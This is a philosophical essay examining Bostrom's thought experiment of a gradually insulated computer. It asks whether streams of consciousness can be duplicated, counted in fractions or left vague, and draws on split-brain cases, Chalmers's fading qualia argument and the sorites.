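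The surgery differs from Case 1 because the hemispheres are not copies of each other. According to The MIT Press Reader, each consciousness might include only the left or the right half of the visual field after a complete cut. The patient's one visual field would then be split between two streams, whereas fully dividing the computer produces two complete visual fields.

iCog's *split brains and the compositional metaphysics of consciousness* points out that each hemisphere can support more or less normal consciousness without the other. Even in an intact brain, then, each hemisphere meets Bostrom's requirement that it would produce experience alone. But this doesn't mean that an intact brain contains two copies of a stream, because the hemispheres are not insulated from each other and they deal with different information.

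The surgery comes closest to duplicating a fragment in the case of emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a patient who sees "TAX" with one hemisphere and "ABLE" with the other, and who also feels a fear that is integrated with both. There might be one fear that both hemispheres share, or one in each. Defenders of two streams can say there are two fears, but this is hard to check because researchers disagree about which parts of the brain produce emotional experience.

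Surgery also changes what patients do. When the left hemisphere sees "ring" and the right sees "key", the patient typically says "ring", while the left hand may pick out a picture of a key. Bayne considers an argument that such results are evidence of disunity, because if the two experiences were unified, the patient would also have an experience of both words, and there is no sign of one. There is no similar test for the half-divided computer. The two feelings of warmth have the same content, so having both together would give the mind nothing further to report, and the machine behaves the same way at every stage.

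Lockwood's idea of cutting links one after another also covers only part of Case 1. It could explain how two experiences that used to be had together become separate. But before the engineer inserted the first sheet, there was only one feeling of warmth, so she had no link between two feelings to cut. Bostrom still has to explain how the second feeling came to exist, and his explanation depends on a minimum size and duration that nobody has been able to specify.

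## What happens if the insulation thickens everywhere at once?

In Case 2, the engineer thickens the sheet in every component at the same time. When the sheets are partly thickened, we can't say that there are two feelings of warmth but only one sound of a motor, because every part of the circuit is at the same stage. Bostrom argues that we may have to count the streams with a fraction, such as 1.78.

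### A sheet that leaks at random

Bostrom models the thin sheet as a collection of devices, one in each component, that open and close at random. At any given time, each device lets a signal pass between the halves with probability P. Thickening the sheet lowers P. When P is 1, the computer is much like the undivided one, and when P is 0, the insulation is complete.

Real insulators don't open and close, but the model isn't far-fetched. Suppose someone cuts the upper half of a wire, so that the upper gate beyond the cut can receive its signal only through the sheet. If the sheet has resistance *r* and the gate has input resistance *g*, the gate receives

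*g* ÷ (*r* + *g*)

of the full voltage. If it treats anything above half the full voltage as a 1, the signal gets through when *r* is smaller than *g* and fails when *r* is larger. Without noise, there would be an exact thickness at which the lower half could no longer rescue the upper one. With noise, the signal sometimes gets through and sometimes fails when *r* is close to *g*, so P falls smoothly from 1 to 0. It falls very quickly, though. If the signal is one volt and the noise is a few millionths of a volt, nearly all of the fall happens while the sheet's resistance rises by about a hundredth of one per cent.

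As with the complete sheet, none of this affects the program while it runs. P affects only what would have happened if the halves had differed, so anyone who thinks unused connections are irrelevant will say the number of streams doesn't depend on P.

### When the devices rarely change

In Bostrom's Case 2a, the devices settle at random before the program starts and then stay as they are. Some components end up insulated and others don't, so this is Case 1 with the insulated components chosen at random.

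We can work out the odds for the invented chain of twelve components, in which a second experience needs six insulated components in a row. The row can start at component 1, or at any of components 2 to 7 if the device just before it is open. The chance of a second experience is therefore

(1 − P)⁶ × (1 + 6P).

This is about 6 in a million when P is 0.9, 1 in 16 when P is 0.5, and 85% when P is 0.1. A thicker sheet makes a second experience more likely, but it doesn't change how fully that experience exists. If the engineer built many such chains with P at 0.1, they would average 0.85 extra experiences each, but any single chain would contain either one extra experience or none.

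If the devices change a few times during the run, Bostrom applies the test from Case 1 to each part for as long as it stays insulated.

### Staying apart by luck

In Case 2b, the devices change very often. If P is fairly large, many of them are open at any moment, and cross-links keep forming all over the circuit. Bostrom thinks that the halves can't then act independently, so there is only one stream. But it could happen that every device is closed every time. Suppose that 1,000 devices each open or close just once, independently of one another, and that P is 0.01. The chance that they all block is

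0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. With only 100 devices and P at 0.5, the chance is 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 in 10³¹. If the 1,000 devices change 1,000 times each, even a P of 0.01 brings the chance down to about 1 in 10⁴³⁶⁵. Still, with enough attempts we should expect such a run eventually. Would it contain two streams?

There is a good case for saying yes. If someone had given the upper half different inputs during this run, and the devices had opened and closed exactly as they did, each half would still have computed its own result. This is the independence Bostrom looked for at step 3. Similarly, if two prisoners are in neighbouring cells joined by a door with a faulty lock, and the door happens to stay shut all night, they spend the night apart, however likely the door was to open.

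This answer also makes every other run a version of Case 1 in which the pattern of insulation keeps changing. When P is 0.01, a signal passes through about 100 components on average before it reaches an open device. An ordinary run would therefore contain many short separated segments and hardly any long ones. If a second experience needs a million components, it will almost never occur, and the answer doesn't require a fraction of a stream to exist.

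Bostrom considers one reason for saying no, which is that a system may have to be somewhat reliable to implement a computation at all. A machine that has no internal reliability and goes through the right states by chance only mimics the program. Reliability comes in degrees, so on this view duplication would too. Every fragment would be duplicated to the same partial degree, whereas in Case 1 only the number of duplicated fragments varied.

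However, the gates in both halves of the computer are perfectly reliable. Only the separation between the halves depends on luck, and the example of the prisoners suggests that a lucky separation is as good as any other while it lasts. So I think that if a properly insulated computer contains two streams, so does a run in which every device really was closed.

The comparison with the prisoners fails for a sheet with no doors in it. A real sheet with a resistance close to *g* would pass a signal with a certain probability if one arrived, rather than being open at some moments and closed at others. Since the halves match, no signal arrives, and there is no fact about whether the halves were connected on a particular run. Runs therefore don't differ in this respect, and we have only P to go on. This version gives us a reason to consider fractional answers, and Bostrom draws the corresponding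 distinction when he turns to a simpler machine.

### One computer with unreliable gates

The simpler machine is a single computer with unreliable parts and no insulation. Bostrom introduces it to show that people who reject Duplication face the same problem. If fractions arise even in one machine, they can't be an objection to the claim that two machines have two streams.

He imagines an AND gate that follows its rule 95% of the time and otherwise gives a random output. If the random output is 0 as often as it is 1, the gate is right 97.5% of the time. The chance that 1,000 such operations all come out right is 0.975¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 100 billion, so the machine nearly always departs from the program. Bostrom is interested in the rare run that goes through exactly the right states. He describes three ways in which this could happen:

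- Each gate has a reliable core that a chance device sometimes disables, and on this run it disables none of them.
- The chance device disables some of the cores, but those gates happen to give the right outputs anyway.
- The gates have no reliable core. Each one simply has a certain probability of giving each output.

If no core failed, Bostrom thinks the computer really ran the program, because every component had the right disposition and used it. If some gates gave the right output by chance, he thinks the computer only mimicked the program, because those gates had lost the relevant dispositions. About one correct output in 39 comes from a disabled gate, so a successful run of 1,000 operations contains about 26 chance outputs on average, and nearly all successful runs contain some.

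Bostrom's verdict on the guesses seems too strict. Suppose a computer performs a billion operations and one gate guesses right for a single tick. If that means the program didn't run, and running it is what produces experience, then a whole stream has vanished because of one gate. Bostrom rejects that kind of sudden change elsewhere. It would fit better with his treatment of Case 1 to say that the computer is missing at most the fragments that depended on the gate. A computer with many guesses would then have a stream with many gaps, and we still wouldn't need fractions.

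Gates with no reliable core are harder to deal with. Bostrom's example is an AND gate that gives the right output with probability 0.99 whatever its inputs are. When this gate gives the right output, there is no further fact about whether it worked or was right by chance, so we can't sort the gates into those that contributed to the stream and those that didn't.

Bostrom lines up a series of such computers, each on a run that happens to go perfectly. The gates are fully reliable at one end and completely random at the other. His argument then runs as follows:

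1. With fully reliable gates, the computer implements the program and produces a stream of experience.
2. With completely random gates, it implements nothing, so there is no stream.
3. All the gates in an intermediate computer are equally unreliable, so it can't produce some fragments of the stream and leave out others.
4. It is implausible that the whole stream disappears when the gates become very slightly less reliable.
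5. So an intermediate computer produces the whole stream, but to a lesser degree.

Someone who thinks only activity matters might reject the second step, since the random computer goes through the same states as the reliable one. But Zuboff's story of the scattered neurons suggested that each part of a stream has to act on the next, and the inputs to a completely random gate have no effect on its output. In Bostrom's gate, changing the inputs from 1 and 0 to 1 and 1 raises the probability of a 1 from 0.01 to 0.99. In a less reliable gate, the same change might raise it only from 0.4 to 0.6. The inputs' influence fades gradually, so the argument doesn't depend on accepting a counterfactual account of implementation.

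Bostrom also denies that the experience would grow fainter as the gates get worse, because the intermediate computer goes through the same states as the reliable one, and for a computationalist the program determines what the experience is like. He proposes that the quantity of experience changes instead. He considers calling this "intensity" but finds the word misleading, since an intense pain feels different from a mild one. A computer might then produce 0.85 of a stream that feels exactly like a whole one. Two computers that produced 0.89 each would together give the 1.78 that he mentions.

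Bostrom applies the same idea to the partly insulated computer by treating each pair of half-gates as one larger component that can respond in two ways. Suppose the upper half of an AND gate receives 1 and 1 and the lower half receives 1 and 0. The halves can respond separately, giving 1 and 0, or pool their inputs and both give the same output. When the pair has only some probability of responding each way, he says, the number of streams can again be a fraction.

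### Which fraction?

Bostrom says where the scale begins and ends, but he gives no rule for the numbers in between. It's surprisingly hard to supply one.

One natural measure is how much the inputs change the probability of the output. For his AND gate, this is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, which would give 0.98 of a stream. This measure gives 1 for a perfect gate and 0 for a random one, as it should, and 0.85 for a gate that is right 92.5% of the time. Another measure is the chance that the whole run comes out right. For 1,000 operations with the same gate, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.00004 of a stream. This number keeps shrinking as the run gets longer, so how much experience someone has of a sip of tea would, oddly, depend on whether we counted just the sip or the whole afternoon.

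Bostrom's argument leaves open whether to measure reliability by single gates or by groups of gates. Engineers can make a reliable machine from unreliable parts by replacing each gate with three and taking a majority vote. If each gate is wrong 1% of the time and the vote itself never goes wrong, the majority is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. This computer would count as 0.98 of a stream if we measure its gates, but 0.9994 if we measure its votes.

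For the thickening sheet, different rules can disagree by almost an entire stream. If we go component by component, each pair acts as one with probability P and as two with probability 1 − P. The average is

P × 1 + (1 − P) × 2 = 2 − P.

We could instead treat the computer as a whole and count one stream plus the chance that all 1,000 devices would block. The table compares the two methods.

| P for each device | Streams, judged by component | Streams, judged by whole computer |
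|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | Almost exactly 1 |
| 0.22 | 1.78 | Almost exactly 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 1.00004 |
| 0.000001 | 1.999999 | 1.999 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |

The lack of a rule doesn't refute Bostrom. Nobody has a rule for which computations produce experience either, and he only needs to claim that the quantity changes smoothly. But the quantity could change smoothly and still stay within a billionth of 1 until the sheet was nearly perfect, then climb steeply to 2. He would then have shown that fractional streams are possible in principle, but almost every computer anyone could build would have very nearly a whole number of streams.

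### Can an experience partly occur?

Bostrom expects someone to object that an experience either occurs or doesn't. He replies that the computer changes gradually from implementing the program to not implementing it, and it would be arbitrary if the experience didn't change gradually as well. He adds that under Duplication, whether an experience exists is already more than a yes-or-no matter, since there can be one, two or more copies of a given kind of experience.

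The reply about copies is weak. A library can own no copies of a novel, or one, or five, but this doesn't show that it could own 0.85 of a copy in the sense Bostrom needs. (A copy with pages missing would be like the partial duplication of Case 1.) The appeal to gradual change is better but not conclusive, because some theories get whole numbers from gradual changes. Schwitzgebel and Nelson point out that the mathematics of integrated information theory always gives a whole number of subjects. They regard this as a fault, since tiny differences in structure can make arbitrarily large differences to the number. I agree that it's a fault, but someone with independent reasons to believe the theory could accept it.

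A more familiar worry is that nobody can imagine being a fraction of a subject. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that this is no evidence against such subjects, just as our inability to imagine a bat's echolocation is no evidence that bats don't experience it. Bostrom hardly needs this reply, because he holds that having 0.85 of a stream is just like having a whole one. Anyone can therefore imagine what it would be like, though not what makes it 0.85.

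### Ten minds with 0.3 units of pain

Suppose the quantity of a pain falls from 1 unit to 0.3 while the pain feels the same. Bostrom says there is less pain in the same sense as when two people had the pain and now only one does. He adds that if we want to talk about subjects of experience, we should allow fractions of subjects too. In a footnote, he says that a continuous quantity of experience is formally no more mysterious than the length of a stick.

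When the quantity of experience falls from 1 to 0.3, we can't point to somebody who has stopped suffering, as we can when two sufferers become one. Bostrom can consistently say that 0.7 of a subject has stopped suffering, but this relies on the idea he is trying to explain. Lengths are easier to understand because we can put two short sticks end to end and compare them with a long one. To do the same for experience, we need to know what two half-streams would be equivalent to.

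Bostrom suggested earlier that Duplication gets part of its meaning from its consequences for what we should do and believe, and fractions could get theirs in the same way. On the side of belief, someone who reasons as if their experience were a random draw could give a fractional stream a smaller chance of being theirs. Suppose you know that you are in one of two computers with identical experiences, and that one has a full stream while the other has 0.3. The chance that you are in the computer with the full stream is then

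1 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 77%.

Suppose ten computers each contain 0.3 units of a severe pain, two others each contain a full unit, and you can stop the pain in only one group. If we add up the quantities, the ten computers contain 3 units and the pair contains 2, so you should help the ten. If there were six computers instead of ten, they would contain only 1.8 units, and you should help the pair. You would then leave six minds in pain because their gates were less reliable, even though the pain was as bad for each of them as it was for the other two.

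This is very hard to accept. Bostrom could say that we find it hard because we can't help thinking of the six as complete subjects. Perhaps, but we think of them that way because each one's experience is the same from the inside as a complete subject's would be. The example casts doubt on the assumption that a smaller quantity of a pain would matter proportionately less, though it doesn't show that fractional quantities are impossible.

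One could reject fractions and say it is indeterminate whether an intermediate computer has a stream. Bostrom replies that even if our present concept of a mind leaves this open, we could make the concept more precise by introducing fractions. We could then state truths that the old concept couldn't express, and he thinks these might matter if people one day build such systems. But when he introduced Duplication, he also insisted that a verbal convention can't settle whether to copy a brain in pain, and the same must be true here. If fractions are a refinement we choose, calling a pain 0.3 of a unit gives us no reason to care about it less. He needs the number to describe a difference that existed before we chose the words. If it does, his reply concedes too much to those who say the matter is indeterminate.

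### Replacing neurons with silicon

If the quantity of experience can change while everything feels the same, this affects a well-known argument that machines could be conscious. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends the principle of organisational invariance. It states that if two systems have the same functional organisation, down to a fine enough level of detail, their experiences feel the same, whatever the systems are made of. His fading qualia argument supports the principle by asking what would happen if it were false. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.)

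Suppose a robot with silicon chips has the same organisation as your brain but no experience at all. Surgeons could turn you into a copy of this robot by replacing your neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. You would be conscious at the start and unconscious at the end, so your experience would have to do one of two things:

1. It might vanish suddenly, when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron. Chalmers thinks this would require a break in the laws of nature unlike any we know of, at a completely arbitrary point.
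2. It might fade. Halfway through, a patient called Joe would be watching a basketball game and seeing faint pink where you would see bright red. Yet Joe's brain works exactly as yours does, so he would praise the vivid uniforms and believe what he said.

Chalmers finds Joe very implausible. Joe is rational and attentive, but he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. When people fall asleep, their experience fades, but their abilities fade too, and they don't keep insisting that they are wide awake. Some people with brain damage deny that they are blind, but their reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't. Since sudden disappearance and fading are both so unlikely, Chalmers concludes that experience stays the same throughout and that the robot is conscious.

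In the philosopher John Searle's version, the patient realises with horror that he is going blind, while his voice calmly reports seeing a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain would produce the horror. The remaining neurons are doing what they always did, and it would be strange if the chips produced it.

Chalmers also denies that his argument is a sorites. He accepts that there could be a smooth series of cases between full experience and none, but he objects to what the middle cases would be like.

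Bostrom's proposal offers a middle case without that problem. Joe could see the same bright red as you, and his headache could be just as bad, while the quantity of his experience fell to half a unit and eventually to zero. He would be right about how everything looked and felt, because none of that had changed. If this is possible, experience can fade without the many errors that Chalmers found so implausible. Bostrom says this weakens one argument for organisational invariance but leaves open whether the principle is true. His earlier draft describes the unreliable computer but doesn't mention fading qualia.

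I think the reply works to a limited extent, but the unreliable computer gives it little support. In that computer, the quantity of experience falls because the gates become less reliable at running the program. Joe's chips are as reliable as the neurons they replaced, and his functional organisation never changes, so a computationalist has no reason to think that his quantity of experience would fall. The proposal is useful mainly to someone who already believes that silicon can't produce experience and wants a less bizarre account of Joe.

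Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, raises a different objection, about the end of the series. If reducing the quantity of experience never changes its character, the robot must still have that experience. If the character stays the same only until the last step, a vivid experience suddenly disappears at that step, and Bostrom never challenged Chalmers's rejection of sudden disappearance.

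Bostrom has a good answer available. Suppose your brain has 10¹¹ neurons, and replacing each one removes an equal share of the quantity of your experience. Just before the last replacement, a hundred-billionth of that quantity is left, and afterwards there is none. The colours in that tiny remainder stay bright until it vanishes. Chalmers would count this as a sudden disappearance, since he says that experiences should lose their brightness before they vanish, but his reasons for rejecting sudden disappearance don't apply. The quantity falls by the same amount with every neuron, so there is no break in the laws of nature, and the point where the last biological neuron is replaced isn't an arbitrary place for the experience to end.

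Mogensen prefers to say that Joe has no fainter experience, and that it is indeterminate whether he still has the original one. His paper also uses a comparison to show how an experience could diminish without seeming to. If someone writes over and over that a man called Teru is wearing bright yellow socks, pressing less hard each time, the writing gets fainter until there is no sentence left, but the sentences never describe the socks as any less bright. In the same way, whatever carries an experience could deteriorate while the colours in the experience stayed vivid.

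That supports Bostrom's claim that the colours don't have to fade, but not his way of counting. A faint sentence is still one sentence, and two faint ones don't add up to one dark one. If experiences are like the writing, an unreliable computer has one poorly supported stream, and there is no reason to count it as 0.85 of a stream.

### Do degrees of consciousness help?

Some philosophers think that talk of degrees is a mistake. *4. The Negative Semantic Argument*, a post on the Brains blog, claims that a mental state either is phenomenally conscious, meaning that it feels like something to be in it, or isn't. People can be half awake or barely make out a shape in the mist, but it definitely feels like something to be half awake. If that is right, these everyday cases are changes in what someone experiences, and they don't support the idea that an experience can partly exist.

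Bostrom largely agrees about the everyday cases. He notes that the quality of experience changes in infants, simpler animals and people going under anaesthetic. It may become more fragmented, for example, or the fragments may become briefer. The quantity might change too, but we couldn't tell the two changes apart, so he uses computers that go through exactly the same states.

Andrew Lee argues in *Degrees of Consciousness* (2023) that the best-known objections to degrees of consciousness fail. He holds that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is true, and that most theories imply it does. Lee and Mankowitz argue in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’* (2026) that it makes sense to ask whether some creatures are more conscious than others, even in the phenomenal sense of the word.

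This work removes a general objection to Bostrom's proposal, but something can come in degrees without coming in fractional numbers. One person can be balder than another, but that doesn't mean a room can contain 1.78 bald people. Similarly, a creature might be less conscious than you and still have one complete stream of experience, with less in it.

Theories of consciousness may also suggest kinds of degree that differ from Bostrom's. According to global workspace theories, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many other systems, such as speech and planning. Schwitzgebel and Nelson ask what we should say if the information reached only 85% of those systems. The shortfall would often affect the creature's behavior. For example, it might be able to point to something but not name it. Bostrom's 0.85 is much harder to detect, because a computer with 0.85 of a stream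 goes through the same states and gives the same answers as one with a whole stream.

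## Is there a sharp line, a vague boundary or a matter of degree?

Counting streams in fractions is only one way to describe a half-insulated computer. The second stream might instead begin at an exact resistance, or there might be a range of resistances at which it is indeterminate whether there is one stream or two. Philosophers have long debated the same options for heaps and baldness. Their answers can also be applied to streams of experience, but some are harder to accept for experience than for heaps of sand.

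### Thirty-five billion small steps

Finney's variable resistances give the cleanest version of the sorites. Suppose a resistance joins every point in the upper half of the computer to the matching point in the lower half, and an engineer raises all the resistances together. She starts at a thousandth of an ohm, where the halves behave like a single piece of copper, and stops at a trillion ohms, where they might as well be in different cities. Each step raises the resistance by one part in a billion, so the whole series takes

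ln(10¹⁵) ÷ 10⁻⁹ ≈ 35 billion steps.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. At a thousandth of an ohm, there is one stream.
2. If there is one stream at some resistance, there is still one after the next step.
3. So there is one stream at a trillion ohms.

If Duplication is true, there are two streams at a trillion ohms, so one of the premises must be false. Finney instead rejected Duplication. He saw no objective threshold, so he held that there was a single consciousness at every resistance.

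The lack of a threshold isn't enough to establish Finney's conclusion. A man with no hair is bald, and adding one hair never seems to stop a bald man from being bald, but nobody infers that everyone is bald. A number can also change somewhere in a series without changing at an exact place. To establish his conclusion, Finney would have to show that the number of streams, unlike baldness, can change only at a sharp line.

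### Two thresholds in the wiring

He may also have given up on a threshold too soon. The program runs identically throughout the series, but what the two halves could do changes at particular resistances.

Suppose the engineer tries to give the halves of a wire different signals. One source drives the upper half to the full voltage V through a resistance s₁, and another holds the lower half at zero through a resistance s₂. If *r* is the resistance between the halves, and we ignore the small current that the gates draw, the upper half sits at

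V × (*r* + s₂) ÷ (*r* + s₁ + s₂).

The next gate reads this as a 1 if it is more than half of V, which happens when *r* is greater than s₁ − s₂. Similarly, the lower half keeps its 0 when *r* is greater than s₂ − s₁. So the halves can carry different signals once *r* exceeds the difference between the two sources' resistances, which is 10 ohms if the sources are 110 and 100 ohms.

If either half has a break, the other can still carry the signal past it until *r* is about as large as a gate's input resistance, which might be 10,000 ohms.

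| Resistance between the halves | Can they carry different signals? | Can one supply the other past a break? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 ohms | No | Yes |
| 10 to 10,000 ohms | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10,000 ohms | Yes | No |

Someone who thinks independence decides the number of streams could therefore say that the second begins at about 10 ohms. Whether one part of the computer could take over if the other failed matters less, as with the hospital's two generators.

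This answers Finney better than insisting that there must be a line somewhere, but it is incomplete. Noise of a few millionths of a volt blurs the change at 10 ohms over a few hundred thousand of the engineer's steps, and we can run the sorites again inside that range. The difference between real sources also varies from wire to wire, so some parts of the computer would become independent before others. The computer would then divide piece by piece, much as it does when the engineer insulates the components one at a time.

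### A line that nobody could find

Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of epistemicism, holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't discover. On his view, there is an exact number of grains at which a heap begins. This boundary depends on how people use the word "heap", and very slightly different usage would have moved it without our noticing, so anyone who named the right number would be right only by luck.

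On this view, the second premise of the sorites is false at exactly one of the 35 billion steps in dividing the computer. The logic is simple, and we can keep the claim that the number of streams is always one or two.

The trouble is that if the computer were in agony, raising the resistance at that step, say from 10 ohms to 10.00000001 ohms, might create a second agony as bad as the first. The grain of sand that turns a collection into a heap does nothing unusual to the sand, because the line is there only through our use of a word. If the line between one stream and two also depended on our use of a word, crossing it could hardly double the amount of pain in a computer. If it doesn't, Williamson's explanation of our ignorance no longer applies. An epistemicist can easily find another, since one stream and two feel and behave exactly alike and no observation could reveal the difference.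 But there is still no explanation of why the line is at that step and not the next.

In a footnote, Bostrom says that his view is consistent with epistemicism. There could be a definite answer to whether each system has experience, even though systems that have it differ in quantity. A sharp line is hard to accept only when a whole stream of experience depends on it. If the quantity can shrink gradually, hardly any experience is left to vanish at the line, as when surgeons replace the last neuron with a chip.

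### No fact of the matter

A popular alternative is that our use of "heap" doesn't settle where its boundary lies. We could make the word precise in many ways, each with its own minimum number of grains. A statement about heaps is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

For the computer, this makes the second premise false without singling out a step. Every way of making "stream" precise puts the line somewhere, so it is true that some step takes the number from one to two. But different ways put the line at different steps, so it isn't true of any particular step that it makes the change. Many people find this almost as strange as a hidden line. A sharp line also comes back if there is a first step after which it is no longer definitely true that there is one stream. If there is no such step, it is also vague where the vagueness begins,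 and the same question arises about that boundary.

I think this is a very good account of counting computers. At 1,000 ohms, the halves can carry different signals, and each can also compensate when the other fails. We can choose to call them two computers that back each other up or one computer with a lot of spare capacity, and neither description leaves out any fact about the wiring. The account is much harder to accept for counting pains. Someone who says there is no fact about how many streams of agony there are has to mean that the world itself does not settle the number, however precise our language is.

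It is also unclear how anyone should act when it is unsettled whether there is another agony. If the engineer thought raising the resistance had a 50% chance of creating one, she could weigh that risk like any other. Here, though, she would already know all the facts, so there would be no hidden result to worry about. The natural policy is to treat an unsettled agony as bad, but less bad than a definite one. She would then be close to acting on Bostrom's fractions, even if she didn't think they described the case correctly.

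### Degrees of truth and fractions of a stream

Some philosophers say that truth comes in degrees. On this view, "There is one stream" would be completely true at the start, partly true in between, and completely false at the end. If its truth fell evenly, each of the 35 billion steps would reduce it by only about 3 parts in 100 billion. That explains why the second premise seems so plausible: every instance of it is almost completely true, and the tiny shortfalls matter only when we add them up.

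Schwitzgebel and Nelson distinguish an intermediate number of subjects from an indeterminate one. An intermediate number is an exact fraction, such as 0.3589, with nothing unsettled about it. If the number is indeterminate, it is unsettled whether there is a subject, and no exact figure between zero and one is correct. They add that a figure such as 0.9 could also measure how close an unsettled case is to being definitely one subject. A figure such as 1.78 streams is therefore ambiguous, since it could mean that there is 0.78 of a second stream or that it is 78% true that there is a second stream. In their experience, philosophers accept indeterminacy more readily than fractions, partly because it is hard to see what would make a system 0.8 of a subject rather than 0.7.

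Degrees of truth need the same kind of explanation, since something would have to make "there are two streams" 78% true rather than 77% true. They also leave a first step at which "there is one stream" stops being completely true. But nothing dramatic has to happen at that step, which is an advantage over a sharp line at which a whole new stream appears.

### Can it be unsettled whether there is any experience?

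These options all require that streams can be vague. Michael Antony argued in 2008 that our concept of a conscious state is sharp, because we can't conceive of a borderline conscious state as we can a borderline heap. Schwitzgebel and Nelson show how strong this thought is with the example of Marcel, a man drinking tea and remembering his childhood bedroom. We take away the tea, then most of the bedroom, until he remembers only the glow of a night light. However faint we make the glow, he still seems to be having an experience until we remove it, and then he is having none.

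Jonathan Simon argued in 2017 that consciousness has no borderline cases. His argument uses zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically just like us but have no experience. He thinks that if a case is borderline, some description of it should show a competent speaker why. For example, a description of a man's scalp can show why he is a borderline case of baldness. But if zombies are conceivable, then whatever a creature's physical description, we can still conceive of it having no experience at all, so no physical description could show that its consciousness was borderline.

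On the other side, Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, defends cases in which it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that there is something it is like to be a creature, though being half awake doesn't qualify. In *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), he argues that if such states exist, we should expect to fail to imagine them, because asking what one is like means asking us to imagine a definite character that it doesn't have. Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest that creatures who often passed through these states might have a word for them, such as "mizzy", and might remember them in an equally mizzy way.

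This answers Antony's kind of argument, but it doesn't show that mizzy states exist. The reason to believe they do is that consciousness seems to depend on complicated physical processes, which nearly always have borderline cases. *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* gives the example of ignition, in which information enters a global workspace. Engineers could build an AI system that allowed half-ignitions.

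Simon's argument needs a different answer. If zombies are conceivable, then a full physical description of someone who is wide awake doesn't show that they are conscious, and we shouldn't expect such a description to reveal borderline cases when it can't reveal clear ones. His demand for a revealing description is fair for "bald", but I don't see why it should apply to "conscious", since even the clear cases don't meet it.

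Both arguments are about whether there is any experience, but the computer has experience at every step of the series. At 10 ohms, somebody is definitely enjoying the warmth of the tea, and the question is whether this happens once or twice. Since two streams would feel exactly like one, there is no halfway feeling to imagine. Antony and Simon could both be right, and the number of streams could still be unsettled.

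### Can "at least two" be vague?

Another argument does apply to numbers. In logical notation, "there are at least two streams" becomes

∃x ∃y (x is a stream, y is a stream, and x ≠ y).

Apart from "stream", the claim "there are two streams" uses only logical words, such as "there is", "and", "not" and "is the same as". Theodore Sider argues that such words can't be vague. A word is vague when several slightly different meanings would suit our use of it equally well. "Heap" plausibly has several such meanings, but a meaning of "there is" that left out some of the things there are would be wrong rather than slightly different. Sider concludes that it can never be vague how many things exist altogether.

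But "stream" isn't a logical word. The number of streams may be vague because "stream" is vague, just as the number of heaps in a builder's yard is often vague because "heap" is. Sider's argument applies to the computer only if a new stream is an extra thing in the world, beyond the hardware and what it does, as a dualist might well believe. The stream's arrival would then change the total number of things.

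A computationalist can avoid it by adopting the view Sider uses his argument to defend, that any collection of things makes up a further thing, however scattered or odd the collection is. On that view, the upper half of the computer, the lower half and the whole all exist at every step of the series, so the number of things never changes. It may still be vague which of them has its own stream.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson mention a related conflict in a footnote. The following three claims can't all be true:

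- Nothing is vague at the most basic level of reality.
- Whether experiences are had together is a basic feature of reality.
- It can be vague whether experiences are had together.

They think the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose work inspired their paper, would have denied the middle claim. Any computationalist who wants a vague number of streams should probably deny it too, and say that experiences are had together because of how the hardware is connected.

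In 1978 Gareth Evans published a general argument about identity which, if it works here, implies that every unsettled case is a case of two streams. Suppose nothing settles whether the upper half's stream is the same as the lower half's. Then the lower stream has the feature that nothing settles whether it is the upper stream. The upper stream lacks this feature, because it is definitely the same as itself. If the two differ in even one feature, they are two streams. The usual reply is that, in the middle of the series, "the upper half's stream" doesn't pick out one definite thing, so we can't ask what features it has. I find that reply convincing, but it adds another drawback to saying there is no fact of the matter, because we can no longer refer to the streams we are trying to count.

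### Galaxies and singularities

In 2008, Mitchell Porter and several other people argued online about a very similar problem in the many-worlds interpretation, in which one world becomes many through a smooth process called decoherence. Porter wanted to know exactly when one world becomes more than one. He thought a world's existence couldn't be vague, because worlds contain observers, and an observer can be certain of existing.

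A commenter answered that if a galaxy slowly divided into two, there would be no exact moment at which one became two, though there would clearly be one at the beginning and two at the end. Porter replied by imagining a singularity at the centre of each galaxy. There would be one singularity at first and two later, and he thought it made no sense to say that this change happened at no exact moment.

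If a stream of experience depends on billions of operations in a computer, it looks much more like a galaxy than like Porter's idea of an observer, which has no parts that could drift away gradually. A galaxy is a large number of stars held together by gravity. Once we know where all the stars are and how they move, there is nothing left to discover about how many galaxies there are.

Porter's best evidence is that we are each certain of our own existence. But I can be certain that I am having an experience without being certain that it is the only experience exactly like it. According to Duplication, a second stream could exist in another machine, and nobody could tell from the inside. So this certainty is a reason to think that the presence of experience is definite, but not that the number of experiences is.

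Another participant objected that reasoning about our place in the world requires a definite answer about which observers exist and in what proportions. Someone replied that only the proportions matter, and 50 to 100 is the same as 100 to 200. That helps only if every computer in the world is equally badly insulated. Suppose a half-insulated computer contains a mind reading 2.7 K on a thermometer, and one ordinary computer contains a mind reading 3.1 K. If we reason as if our experience were a random draw, the chance of seeing 2.7 K is 1/2 if the first computer has one stream and 2/3 if it has two, so there is no definite chance if the number of streams is indefinite.

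### Between one mind and 201

Recent work on cases where the number of minds is unsettled tends to start with brains or robots that have different experiences. Schwitzgebel and Nelson take one example from the philosopher Luke Roelofs, who imagines joining two brains one neural connection at a time until they form a single subject. They point out that anyone who insists that the number of subjects can only change suddenly must insist on this for every pair of minds and every possible way of joining them slowly, since a single unsettled moment in one such process would refute the view. Even familiar examples of sudden change in nature are imperfect. Water passes through intermediate states as it freezes, although it seems to freeze at an exact temperature.

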